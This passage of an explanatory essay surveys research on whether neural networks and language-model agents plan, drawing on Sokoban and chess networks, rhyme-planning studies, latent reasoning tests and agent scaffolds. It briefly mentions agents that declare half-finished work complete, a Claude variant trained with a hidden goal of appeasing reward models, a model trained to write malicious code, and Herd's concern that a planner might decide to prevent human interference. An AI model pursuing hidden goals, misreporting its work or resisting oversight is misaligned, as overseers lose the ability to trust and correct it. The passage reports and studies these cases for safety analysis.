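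This network plans in the full sense of the word. It also searches, because it develops competing paths and keeps the one with the strongest activation, though it scores them crudely. In one test, the researchers started it with two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of completion, and it chose the longer one.

The weights that extend a path also encode where a box ends up after a push, so the network has learned part of a world model. It did so even though engineers call its training "model-free", meaning that the training neither supplies a model nor requires the network to learn one.

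A defender of premise 3 could object that the designers gave the network a grid and repeated passes, which suit this kind of planning. The poor results without a grid show that these choices helped. But the designers wrote no rule for proposing a path, detecting a dead end or choosing between routes, so someone inspecting the code would not find a planner. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feedforward ResNet, so repeated passes may not be essential.

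### Repeating the Sokoban findings

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path channels and extension weights in four more networks, which they trained separately. Most of these also had the competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore not unique to one network, though all five have the same design. In the original network, the competition had appeared after 19 million of the two billion training steps. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

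Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network formed internal plans. The agents had no web access and did not receive the results of Bush and colleagues' 2025 paper. On average, they recovered 75.8% of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from that paper. They were good at finding probes that worked but struggled to edit the network's plans, and they missed that paths grow from both ends.

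The study only modestly supports the original findings, because Chung also co-wrote the 2025 paper and the language models may have seen it in training. The study is more informative about inspection, since it suggests that AI agents can already help detect a learned plan but that working out how a network produces one is harder.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a much larger network than the Sokoban ones. The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on neural networks, which normally combines it with a tree search. When the researchers removed the search and had the network choose each move in a single pass, the network still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

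In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each square. If it looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook has not moved there yet.

To test this, the researchers slightly altered each puzzle's position so that the network no longer rated the original solution best. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. In one middle layer, copying those for the square of the player's second move, such as h4, had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle would have reduced it only to about 37%.

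They also found that one attention head, a part of the network that moves information between squares, often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. It does this through a single number out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could identify the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

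This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but it doesn't show how often. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They also followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternative lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to later moves and alternative lines of play. The network's activations contained information about the player's third and fourth moves, though the signal weakened for moves further ahead and the fourth move seemed close to the limit. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles that each had two roughly equally good first moves. Disturbing the activations for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as expected if the network weighs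 the two lines against each other.

The opponent's replies had little direct effect in these tests, which is odd for a planner, since a plan in chess depends on them. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replies in such puzzles are obvious. Cruz accepts that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The case for planning is therefore weaker in chess than in Sokoban, where researchers have traced how the network builds and drops paths.

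### Correct moves that the final layers override

A network can also find the correct move by looking ahead and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer of the same chess network ranked highest. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the correct move highest but the final output did not.

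When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead still seemed to work. A probe could read the player's second move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The network went wrong in its last layers, which increasingly favoured safe play even though the correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles. In 68.3% of the puzzles, it chose a quiet move, one that neither captured a piece nor gave check.

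The researchers then edited the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 519 it had previously failed, though it also failed 129 it had previously solved. This supports the view that a preference for safety overrides the look-ahead, although the researchers have not identified exactly how.

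People do something similar when they stop looking ahead once they foresee a large loss, but the chess network completes the look-ahead and then doesn't use the result. Finding a planning circuit therefore doesn't show that it controls what the system does. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the system couldn't work out the right one, and a small change might bring out that ability.

### Amortised planning and chess without search

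Leela's network learned from a planner. During training, the engine played against itself, using tree search to choose its moves. The search visits promising moves more often than poor ones, and the network learns to predict each move's share of the visits from the position alone. Training reduces

loss = −Σ v(a) ln π(a | s)

where v(a) is the share of visits that went to move a in position s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to that move.

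Suppose a search makes 800 visits, with 600 to a knight move, 150 to a rook move and 50 to a bishop move. The target is then 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. If the network gives the three moves 20%, 60% and 20%, the loss is about 1.40. If it matches the target, the loss falls to its minimum of about 0.70. The trained network can then rank the knight move first without making any of the 800 visits. This is amortised planning, because the computation used for searching during training is spread over every later game.

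*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) applied the idea to a transformer trained on evaluations made by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches. The transformer itself plays without a search program. Jenner and colleagues say it is similar to Leela's network in design and strength, and that networks of this kind arguably approach grandmaster level.

Whether this counts as planning depends on what the network learned. It may have learned to recognise the kinds of move a search tends to choose, in which case the engine did the planning earlier and the network only stores the results. Or it may have learned to look a few moves ahead itself, because that is an efficient way to predict the result of a search. Leela's network looks ahead in some positions and also has general preferences that can override the result, which suggests that training on search results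 can produce both. Jenner and colleagues raise the possibility that the Stockfish-trained transformer looks ahead too, but its playing strength alone can't show whether it does.

Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. An opponent would lose to either one, but the difference matters when the situation changes, as with the noughts-and-crosses table that loses once someone reverses the rules. Cruz proposes testing networks on slightly modified chess to see how far their look-ahead generalises.

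The puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong show one drawback of storing results. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The positions probably never came up in the network's training, so it favored the kinds of moves that work in ordinary games. The full engine can still solve such puzzles if it has enough time to search.

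Stored planning, like the learned habits in LeCun's design, counts against premise 2 only if the premise requires planning to happen while the system acts. In the chess case, a program with built-in search had done the planning beforehand. The Sokoban networks are better evidence against premise 3 because they learned to plan from rewards alone, with no planner to copy.

### Foraging in an open world

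In chess and Sokoban, the player sees the whole board. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that see only a small part of their surroundings. Their simulated landscape, ForageWorld, is 96 by 96 squares, and an agent sees a 9-by-11 window of it. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food runs out where the agent has eaten, so the agent must move on and come back later. Each attempt uses a new landscape.

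The researchers trained recurrent networks by rewarding them for keeping health, food, water and energy above half. The agents had no built-in world model or list of places with food. At first they explored in widening loops around the starting point, but later they went directly back to places where they had found food, preferring those where they had eaten less. Agents with a feedforward network in place of the recurrent part did much worse, so memory was important for the task. Some agents were also trained to estimate their own position. Agents without this extra training did worse in large landscapes but not in small ones.

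Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this behaviour as "planning-like", a suitably cautious term. An agent that remembers where food was, and roughly where it is now, can walk straight back without comparing possible futures. It could choose where to go by a rule such as "go where I have eaten least". The behaviour is therefore much weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban edits. It is better evidence of goal-directedness without a built-in planner, because the agents kept themselves fed in unfamiliar places while meeting several needs at once.

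### Games that reward foresight

All these networks learned in settings that favour looking ahead. A single bad push can ruin a Sokoban level, and Leela's network learned from the results of a search. Sokoban also suits a network with a grid, because each push affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

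The learned planning also has a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their network on zigzag levels larger than the 10-by-10 boards it had trained on. It solved levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, because the activations that mark a path faded with distance. A 20% increase in the weights that maintain and extend the path let it solve levels up to 25 by 25. The chess network looks ahead about four of the player's own moves. Both ranges are far shorter than a project that takes months would require, although people also look only a short way ahead and still pursue distant goals.

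The designers also chose what to reward, and nobody has shown that these networks could plan for a different goal. When Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban network, they changed its route but not its aim of getting boxes onto targets. The network is therefore a clear counterexample to premise 3, but it poses no danger itself because its plans only concern the board.

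## Planning found inside language models

Learning to predict only the next token doesn't mean a language model can't plan. Leela's chess network also outputs one move at a time, yet it sometimes looks ahead.

Predicting the next word well can even require a guess about a later one. Suppose a sentence begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is probably "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. If a model expects "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with 0.2, it should give

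P(an) = 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8

A model that took no account of the noun would tend to choose "a", which is much more common in English.

Training therefore encourages a network to look ahead, but perhaps only weakly, because it mostly uses text that people have already written. If the network wrongly predicts "a", the correct "an" still appears in its input for the next prediction, so the mistake does not affect later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this as one reason why planning might be rare. They add that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may encourage planning more, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

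### Two conditions for internal planning

According to Hanna and Ameisen, a language model plans internally only if it has a representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions.

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

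A probe that predicts a later word establishes neither condition, as the example of a model counting in twos showed. Even a successful intervention may establish only the first. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the activations at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" even without that representation, so writing "is" does not prepare for "Austin". In the sentence about financial records, "an" is correct only because of the noun after it, so a model could meet both conditions there.

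Nainani, Watts and colleagues had already proposed a similar test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). It uses features, patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts such as rabbits. A planning feature must point to a future word. Weakening it early must also change the next word and at least one word in between, and remove the future word from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before the future word, they call the process improvisation.

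### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the team set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes. They expected one process to keep the line meaningful and another to pick a rhyme at the end.

Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

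1. The researchers looked at the newline token, the line break before the second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active there, although the model had not yet written a word of the line.
2. They suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point. The model wrote a different line, about a powerful habit.
3. They suppressed the original rhyme and injected a feature for "green". The model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

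The second step meets both conditions. The edit changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, since "like a starving" fits "rabbit" but would make no sense before "habit". The model also had two candidate endings active at once, and it used the second when the researchers suppressed the first. That resembles a very small search, but nobody has shown that the model worked out a line for each candidate and compared them.

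Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, notes that the edits worked only at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, the injected word appeared in the new line 70% of the time. Anthropic's team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or the tools may have missed some features. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same model because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

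### "An accountant" in five Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen compared five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of models with public weights. The models ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). They wrote sentences like the one about financial records and checked whether each model chose the right article.

All five models chose "a" more than 80% of the time when "a" was right. When "an" was right, the two smallest models always chose "a", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better, and the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time. A related task suggests that the smaller models could work out the later word and still get the earlier one wrong. They could calculate how many dogs remained after some had left, but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

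The researchers then used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate activations into features, to look for the planned noun. Before the 14-billion model wrote "an", features for "accountant" were active and fed into other features that favoured the right article. Two edits tested whether these features mattered:

- In sentences that a model had got right, the researchers set its planning features to zero. The correct article became less likely.
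- In sentences that it had got wrong, they multiplied those features by five. The correct article became much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion models.

Both effects appeared almost entirely in sentences that needed "an". This makes sense, because a model can get "a" right by default and needs the noun only to override that default. Boosting random features did not help.

The effects of the "accountant" feature became much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, leaving only its direct route to "an". This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the feature directly raises the probability of "an", much as one word brings another to mind. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that is less plausible for "is 1" in the sentence about dogs, where the models also had planning features.

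This is good evidence of internal planning, but only for the word right after the choice. The mechanism was also inconsistent. A Spanish version, in which the model had to choose between "el" and "la", was less successful. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer planning features active when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded.

### Couplets in the same models

Rhyme requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, the usual process looked more like improvisation than planning. The model began the second line without much preparation. Near the end of that line, features that track position in the line became active and caused the model to attend to the end of the first line. It then copied the rhyming sound forward and produced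 a word to match.

To test for planning directly, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so the first condition partly held.

For the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from the original and edited lines, then had the model complete each one while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the edited line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when completing that line, but it did so about equally often for both.

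A few couplets showed planning over a short phrase. A feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the feature's word, and larger models did so more often. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

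### Conflicting evidence from 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, describing internal planning as universal among the 23 models they tested. The models came from four families, including Qwen-3, and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, and added it at a single token. This shifted the rhyme in the next line and also changed the words before it. For example, one model's line about soaring "where true joy will sing" became one about soaring "bathed in a golden light".

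Researchers tested for backward planning by deleting the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second, leaving the rest of the second line as the only clue to the rhyme. They then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Tests on answers to questions gave similar results. Steering a model towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye" also changed how often it wrote "a" or "an" before the noun.

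The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model towards the new rhyme when they compared the two lines, and that push could hide a small contribution from the line itself. Maar and colleagues removed the push, so their test is more sensitive. But a line can pass their test even if only its last two or three words prepare for the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model they examined closely, the two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme's influence usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Both studies are therefore consistent with many open models preparing for a rhyme over a few words. Neither shows that these models usually build a whole line around it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

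Nainani and colleagues found that a single model can switch between planning ahead and choosing words as it goes. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed their test for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. This required a comma and then, eight tokens later, the number 1, which means the second item because the programming language counts from zero. A feature for "1" was already active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In another task, a feature for "sort" led the model to start with the list of digits it was about to sort. Without that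 feature, it wrote a different program, which also failed. In other parts of these tasks, the model improvised, sometimes switching methods from one token to the next.

### Where the rhyme information sits

If other models plan rhymes as Haiku did, editing their activations at the newline between a couplet's two lines should change the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* tested this by replacing the activations at one position with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Edits at the newline switched Gemma-3-27B to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, and copying only the outputs of five attention heads there did so 46% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, edits at the newline had almost no effect, although probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations there.

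All three models responded to edits at the last word of the first line, though in Gemma-3-27B only edits to the earlier layers had an effect. This is weaker evidence of planning because the last word sets the rhyme, so changing its activations is rather like changing the prompt. A model that computed the rhyme only at the end of the second line, by attending back to that word, would respond in the same way.

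Jacopin studied two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and at first reported the same kind of planning site as in Haiku. In one test on Gemma, injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.457, but only at one position. According to a July 2026 correction, that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and edits at the newline had no effect. An effect confined to that position would count as improvisation under Nainani and colleagues' criteria. Jacopin also suggested that a network needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme, but now treats this as a hypothesis because it is based on only two models.

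*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that injecting a word at the newline was equally ineffective in the open models it tested and never redirected the rhyme. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines, but it was the first word in 1,540 of them. Getting a model to write an injected word is therefore poor evidence of planning unless the word appears in the planned position.

| Model | Effect of editing the newline | Source |
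|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | redirects the rhyme and rewrites the line | Anthropic |
| Gemma-3-27B | redirects the rhyme up to 63% of the time | *Where's the Plan?* |
| Gemma 2 9B | redirects the rhyme, slightly less well than editing the last word | Maar and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | almost none | *Where's the Plan?* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | almost none | *Where's the Plan?* |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | Jacopin |
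| Llama 3.2 1B | none | Jacopin |

The edit works in a model with 9 billion parameters and fails in one with 70 billion, so size alone doesn't explain this pattern. Within a family, larger models carry more readable information about the rhyme at the newline, but whether they use it also seems to depend on their design or training.

### Larger Claude models

Two later studies at Anthropic returned to the question with newer and more capable models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe activations in words and another to turn the description back into activations. At the newline of the carrot couplet, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to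 "cheese" in the description, and used the result to adjust the model's activations. The model then wrote of hunger "like a ferocious mouse".

This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. One ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. The descriptions can also contain false details. The experiment supports the earlier finding that the newline influences the rhyme, but the edit often failed to give the model a coherent alternative plan.

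The second study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), estimated which words a model's activations make it more likely to write, immediately or later. After a first line ending in "night", Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations already made "fight" more likely, and the model ended the couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the model ended with "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning", the word before the rhyme, meets the second condition, though this is a single example.

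The same study found that models can take several steps, each depending on the last, before writing anything. To say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, Sonnet 4.5 first represented a spider. Replacing that representation with one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successively later layers.

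These models can derive one result from another without writing out the steps, though their fixed number of layers limits how many steps they can chain together. A planner needs this ability, but these examples aren't planning in themselves, because the model isn't choosing between actions.

### From a rhyme to a project

Planning a rhyme is much easier than planning a project. In the couplets used in *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the newline. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning on some planning-competition problems was about 8,000 times as long. In ordinary text, where no rhyme restricts the choice, probes could predict the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Models may still represent later events or topics without the exact words, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) examines this question for events in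 stories.

Writing a rhyme differs from running a project in more than distance. The poet knows in advance where the rhyme has to go and roughly what it must sound like, and only the poet's own writing happens between the start of the line and its end. Someone running a project has to put many dependent steps in order, respond to unpredictable results, and return to the same aim after each setback. None of the rhyme experiments tested any of these abilities.

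There is some evidence that models can retain information about several options. Sion describes work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues finding that, in several tasks, activations preserved information about correct continuations that the model did not use. Sion warns that this information could come from the model comparing the options, but also from general knowledge of how the task works or from what the probe itself learned.

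The experiments still count against premise 3 if a "planning module" means something designers built, since nobody programmed Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose a rhyme and write towards it. The Sokoban network is a stronger counterexample, but premise 4 is usually about language models, and the rhyme studies show that they can learn to plan too.

Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms to choose between "a" and "an" and to write rhyming couplets. They think models learn to plan one common task at a time. Maar and colleagues likewise found that rhyming and answering questions depend on different attention heads. These findings make it less likely that an inspector could find one planning circuit and switch it off. If larger models work the same way, they also lack the single general search process that Wentworth hopes to retarget. But a more capable model could have one, and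 Hanna and Ameisen studied models far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

There is much less evidence about goals. When a model plans a rhyme, the prompt supplies the aim, and the model can drop it at the end of the line. Researchers have found signs of more lasting aims in models trained to have them. Anthropic's team trained a version of Claude to appease the biases of the models that score its answers, and found features related to this hidden goal. The "global workspace" study found words such as "secretly" and "trick" in the activations of a model trained to write malicious code. Neither study showed that the model internally planned a series of steps towards its aim.

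A short internal planning horizon is not much reassurance, because a language model could pursue a long project without holding the whole plan inside the network at once. It can write its plan as text and read it back. People also pursue distant goals without holding the whole plan in mind.

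## Plans written in text, notes and agent software

A language model can carry a result forward to later tokens by writing it down. Once a model has written that a train arrives at 11:20, it can compare that train with another without working out the arrival time again. It can draft, reread and revise a long plan in the same way.

A scaffold can extend this to longer tasks by saving the model's notes in a file and putting them back into its input hours later, when the original text no longer fits.

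### Booking a train to York

Suppose someone asks an agent to get a speaker from London to York by noon for no more than £80. The agent has one tool that searches for tickets, another that books them, and a notes file.

1. The scaffold gives the model the request, a description of the tools and the empty notes file.
2. The model generates candidates by writing down three options: a direct train, a train with a change, and a coach.
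3. The model writes a search request. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The direct train costs £95 and arrives at 10:50, the train with a change costs £62 and arrives at 11:20, and the coach costs £25 and arrives at 12:40.
4. The model compares the candidates. It writes that the direct train is too expensive and the coach too late, so it chooses the train with a change.
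5. The model saves this choice in its notes, which serve as its memory, along with two remaining tasks: book the ticket and send it to the speaker.
6. On the next turn, the scaffold supplies the notes and the model tries to book. The train has sold out. The model goes back to its options, finds that neither of the others meets both limits, and asks whether it may spend £95.

This is search, because the agent generated several options and kept the best. Yet the scaffold's code contains no rule for comparing trains. It passes text to the model, runs whichever tool the model requests, and repeats until the model writes that it has finished. This loop is now so standard that *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, classed only one as mainly about the loop itself.

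Agents differ in how much they plan before acting. A full plan is useful only while its assumptions hold, so agents in unpredictable settings often plan one step, look at the result and plan again, which takes more text. In one comparison that Chen and colleagues describe, agents using data tools wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary. They were as accurate as agents that reasoned again before every action, and used between a third and half as many tokens.

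### A planning module, or paper and pencil?

Some people would say that the York agent has a planning module. *From chat to act*, an article about AI in rheumatology, divides an agent into a model, its tools and an orchestration layer, and places a "reasoning and planning module" in that layer. If the scaffold counts as a module, the York agent is not a counterexample to premise 3, because it works out consequences and has a module. But premise 4 is then false of the agent, though it may be true of the language model inside it. Inspecting the model alone would offer little reassurance, since anyone can add a scaffold later.

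Others would say that a task list only stores text that the model wrote, much as a card stores a person's errands. It doesn't generate or compare options, so they wouldn't count it as a planning module. On this view, premise 4 is true of the York agent, but premise 3 is false because the agent worked out consequences without a module.

The reassuring argument fails either way, because one of its premises is false.

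The York agent's notes file is better described as paper and pencil. Without it, the model could still compare the trains in its reasoning, though on a longer task it might forget what it had chosen. The file would not help a model that couldn't compare trains. Other scaffolds handle more of the planning. LLM-Modulo includes checkers that its designers wrote, and some scaffolds run a search program that calls the model at each step. An inspector would have to read a scaffold to know which kind it is.

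Developers seem to test the scaffold much more than the planning. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications in which over 70% of testing effort went to tools and workflows, and less than 5% to the part in which the model plans.

### Language models in a cognitive architecture

In 2023 Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who spent about 20 years modelling how the brain makes decisions, described a language model and its scaffold as one mind. He compared a language model alone to a person who is excellent at automatic language but has no senses, no memory of events and no executive function, the ability to direct one's own thinking. Early scaffolds such as AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly called a language model to pursue a user's goal, had begun to supply the missing parts. Herd argued that the result is a cognitive architecture like ACT-R, in which the language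 model takes the central role that rule selection has in ACT-R. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* draws a similar parallel between Soar and agents that criticise their own work.

In both Soar agents and language models, look-ahead comes from general machinery combined with knowledge. But an engineer can read a Soar agent's rules, whereas most of a language model's knowledge is in its weights.

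Herd uses the term "steering subsystems" for the parts that direct a system towards goals, and describes three ways they can work:

- A critic, which estimates future reward, trains the system's habits but has no role when the system acts.
- A critic rates the predicted results of possible actions, as in a chess program that looks a few moves ahead.
- The system represents a specific goal, such as starting a business, and works backwards from it to subgoals.

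An agent that begins with an instruction to plan for some goal steers in the last of these ways. Herd thought developers might be unable to resist adding such steering to language models. He thought this could be dangerous because a system that creates its own subgoals might, for example, decide to prevent human interference. But he also saw an advantage in that people can write the agent's main goal in plain language, and making the steering part safe should be somewhat simpler than making the whole system safe.

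This advantage holds only if the written goal is what steers the agent. Herd acknowledged that a network trained by reward might learn to imitate a steering subsystem that nobody designed. The goal in the prompt would then be only one influence on what the agent does.

### The Modular Agentic Planner

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, described a scaffold that does contain a planning module. Language models would often propose walking between rooms that had no door between them, although they recognised the same move as impossible when someone asked about it separately. The researchers concluded that the models had many of the abilities that planning requires but could not coordinate them. Their Modular Agentic Planner, or MAP, leaves the coordination to ordinary code, which calls GPT-4 in six roles:

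- The decomposer sets a subgoal.
- The actor proposes possible moves.
- The monitor rejects moves that break the rules and explains why.
- The predictor describes the situation that each move would produce.
- The evaluator estimates how many moves would remain from there.
- The orchestrator decides whether the agent has reached the goal.

The roles are loosely based on parts of the human prefrontal cortex. The monitor, for instance, corresponds to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflicts.

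The full version of MAP considers two moves and then two more after each, which gives four possible outcomes. It adds the first move towards the best outcome to a stored plan and repeats the process. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, shown examples with written reasoning | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three discs | 11 | 42 | 74 |
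| Tower of Hanoi, four discs | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Shortest route, four steps | 20 | 47 | 95 |
| Best route after a door is locked | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Best route after rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Delivering goods between cities | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

The two tasks where something changed had only 13 problems each. MAP ran without look-ahead on the shortest-route task and the last two tasks, so its gains there came from the other roles.

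Mondal and colleagues then tested MAP on the three-disc puzzle with one part removed at a time. It solved 50% of the problems without the decomposer, 32% without look-ahead and 27% without the monitor, so checking moves against the rules mattered about as much as looking ahead. MAP made about 43 calls to GPT-4 per puzzle, although the puzzles it solved needed only 4.4 moves on average.

MAP is good evidence that a built-in planner helped GPT-4, but not that language models need one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the disguised planning-competition problems without any scaffold.

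### Answering without writing

Researchers can measure how much written reasoning helps a model by removing it. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy problems from school mathematics competitions. The model got 45% right when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% right when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

Greenblatt also had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a competition for strong American school students. When the prompt repeated the question five times, the model could immediately answer about half of the problems it rated at three to four minutes. By this rough measure, it can do a few minutes of a good student's work without writing anything down.

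Text with no information about the problem also helped. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer raised the score from 45% to 51%, and repeating the question had a similar effect. The numbers probably help by letting the network do more computation before it answers. Changing how the prompt described them made almost no difference.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested how many facts a model can link without written reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT). To name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, for example, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. With extra numbers added to the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions with two such steps and 34% of those with three. Every model was at or near chance with four steps.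 The earlier GPT-4 correctly answered only 9.7% of two-step questions.

Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden reasoning. Recalling the facts is also part of the difficulty. When the prompt included tables of the relevant facts and repeated them, Opus 4.5 linked three facts perfectly and four facts over 75% of the time.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used a puzzle that requires choosing an action, which linking facts does not. The model sees a list of links that form several paths of equal length from one starting point. It is given the end of one path and has to name the first stop on it. If the links include 7–4, 4–9 and 9–12, the first stop on the way from 7 to 12 is 4, but the links next to 7 don't show this.

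The researchers trained each model on paths of a single length and rewarded only correct final answers. A small transformer learned to handle three steps, and GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B learned to handle five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off. A model only had to do detectably better than chance to count as handling a length, so these figures are generous. When the researchers trained models to write out the path backwards from its end, the models solved paths of 20 steps, the longest tried, after 20 training updates.

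How many steps a model can plan without writing depends partly on how developers train it. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some trained on five could then handle up to eight. In earlier research, small networks trained on a mixture of short and long paths learned to plan at least 15 steps without writing. Written reasoning greatly helps current models on long problems, but different training could make it less necessary.

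### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

A written plan helps only if the agent keeps the right text and uses it. According to Chen and colleagues, agents on long tasks lose track of earlier decisions, declare half-finished work complete and drift from their goals. Models use information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information near either end. A scaffold can shorten the input by summarising it, but the summary may leave out a detail that a later step needs. Notes also go out of date. In a test where later information revised earlier facts, seven memory systems averaged 27.9% accuracy.

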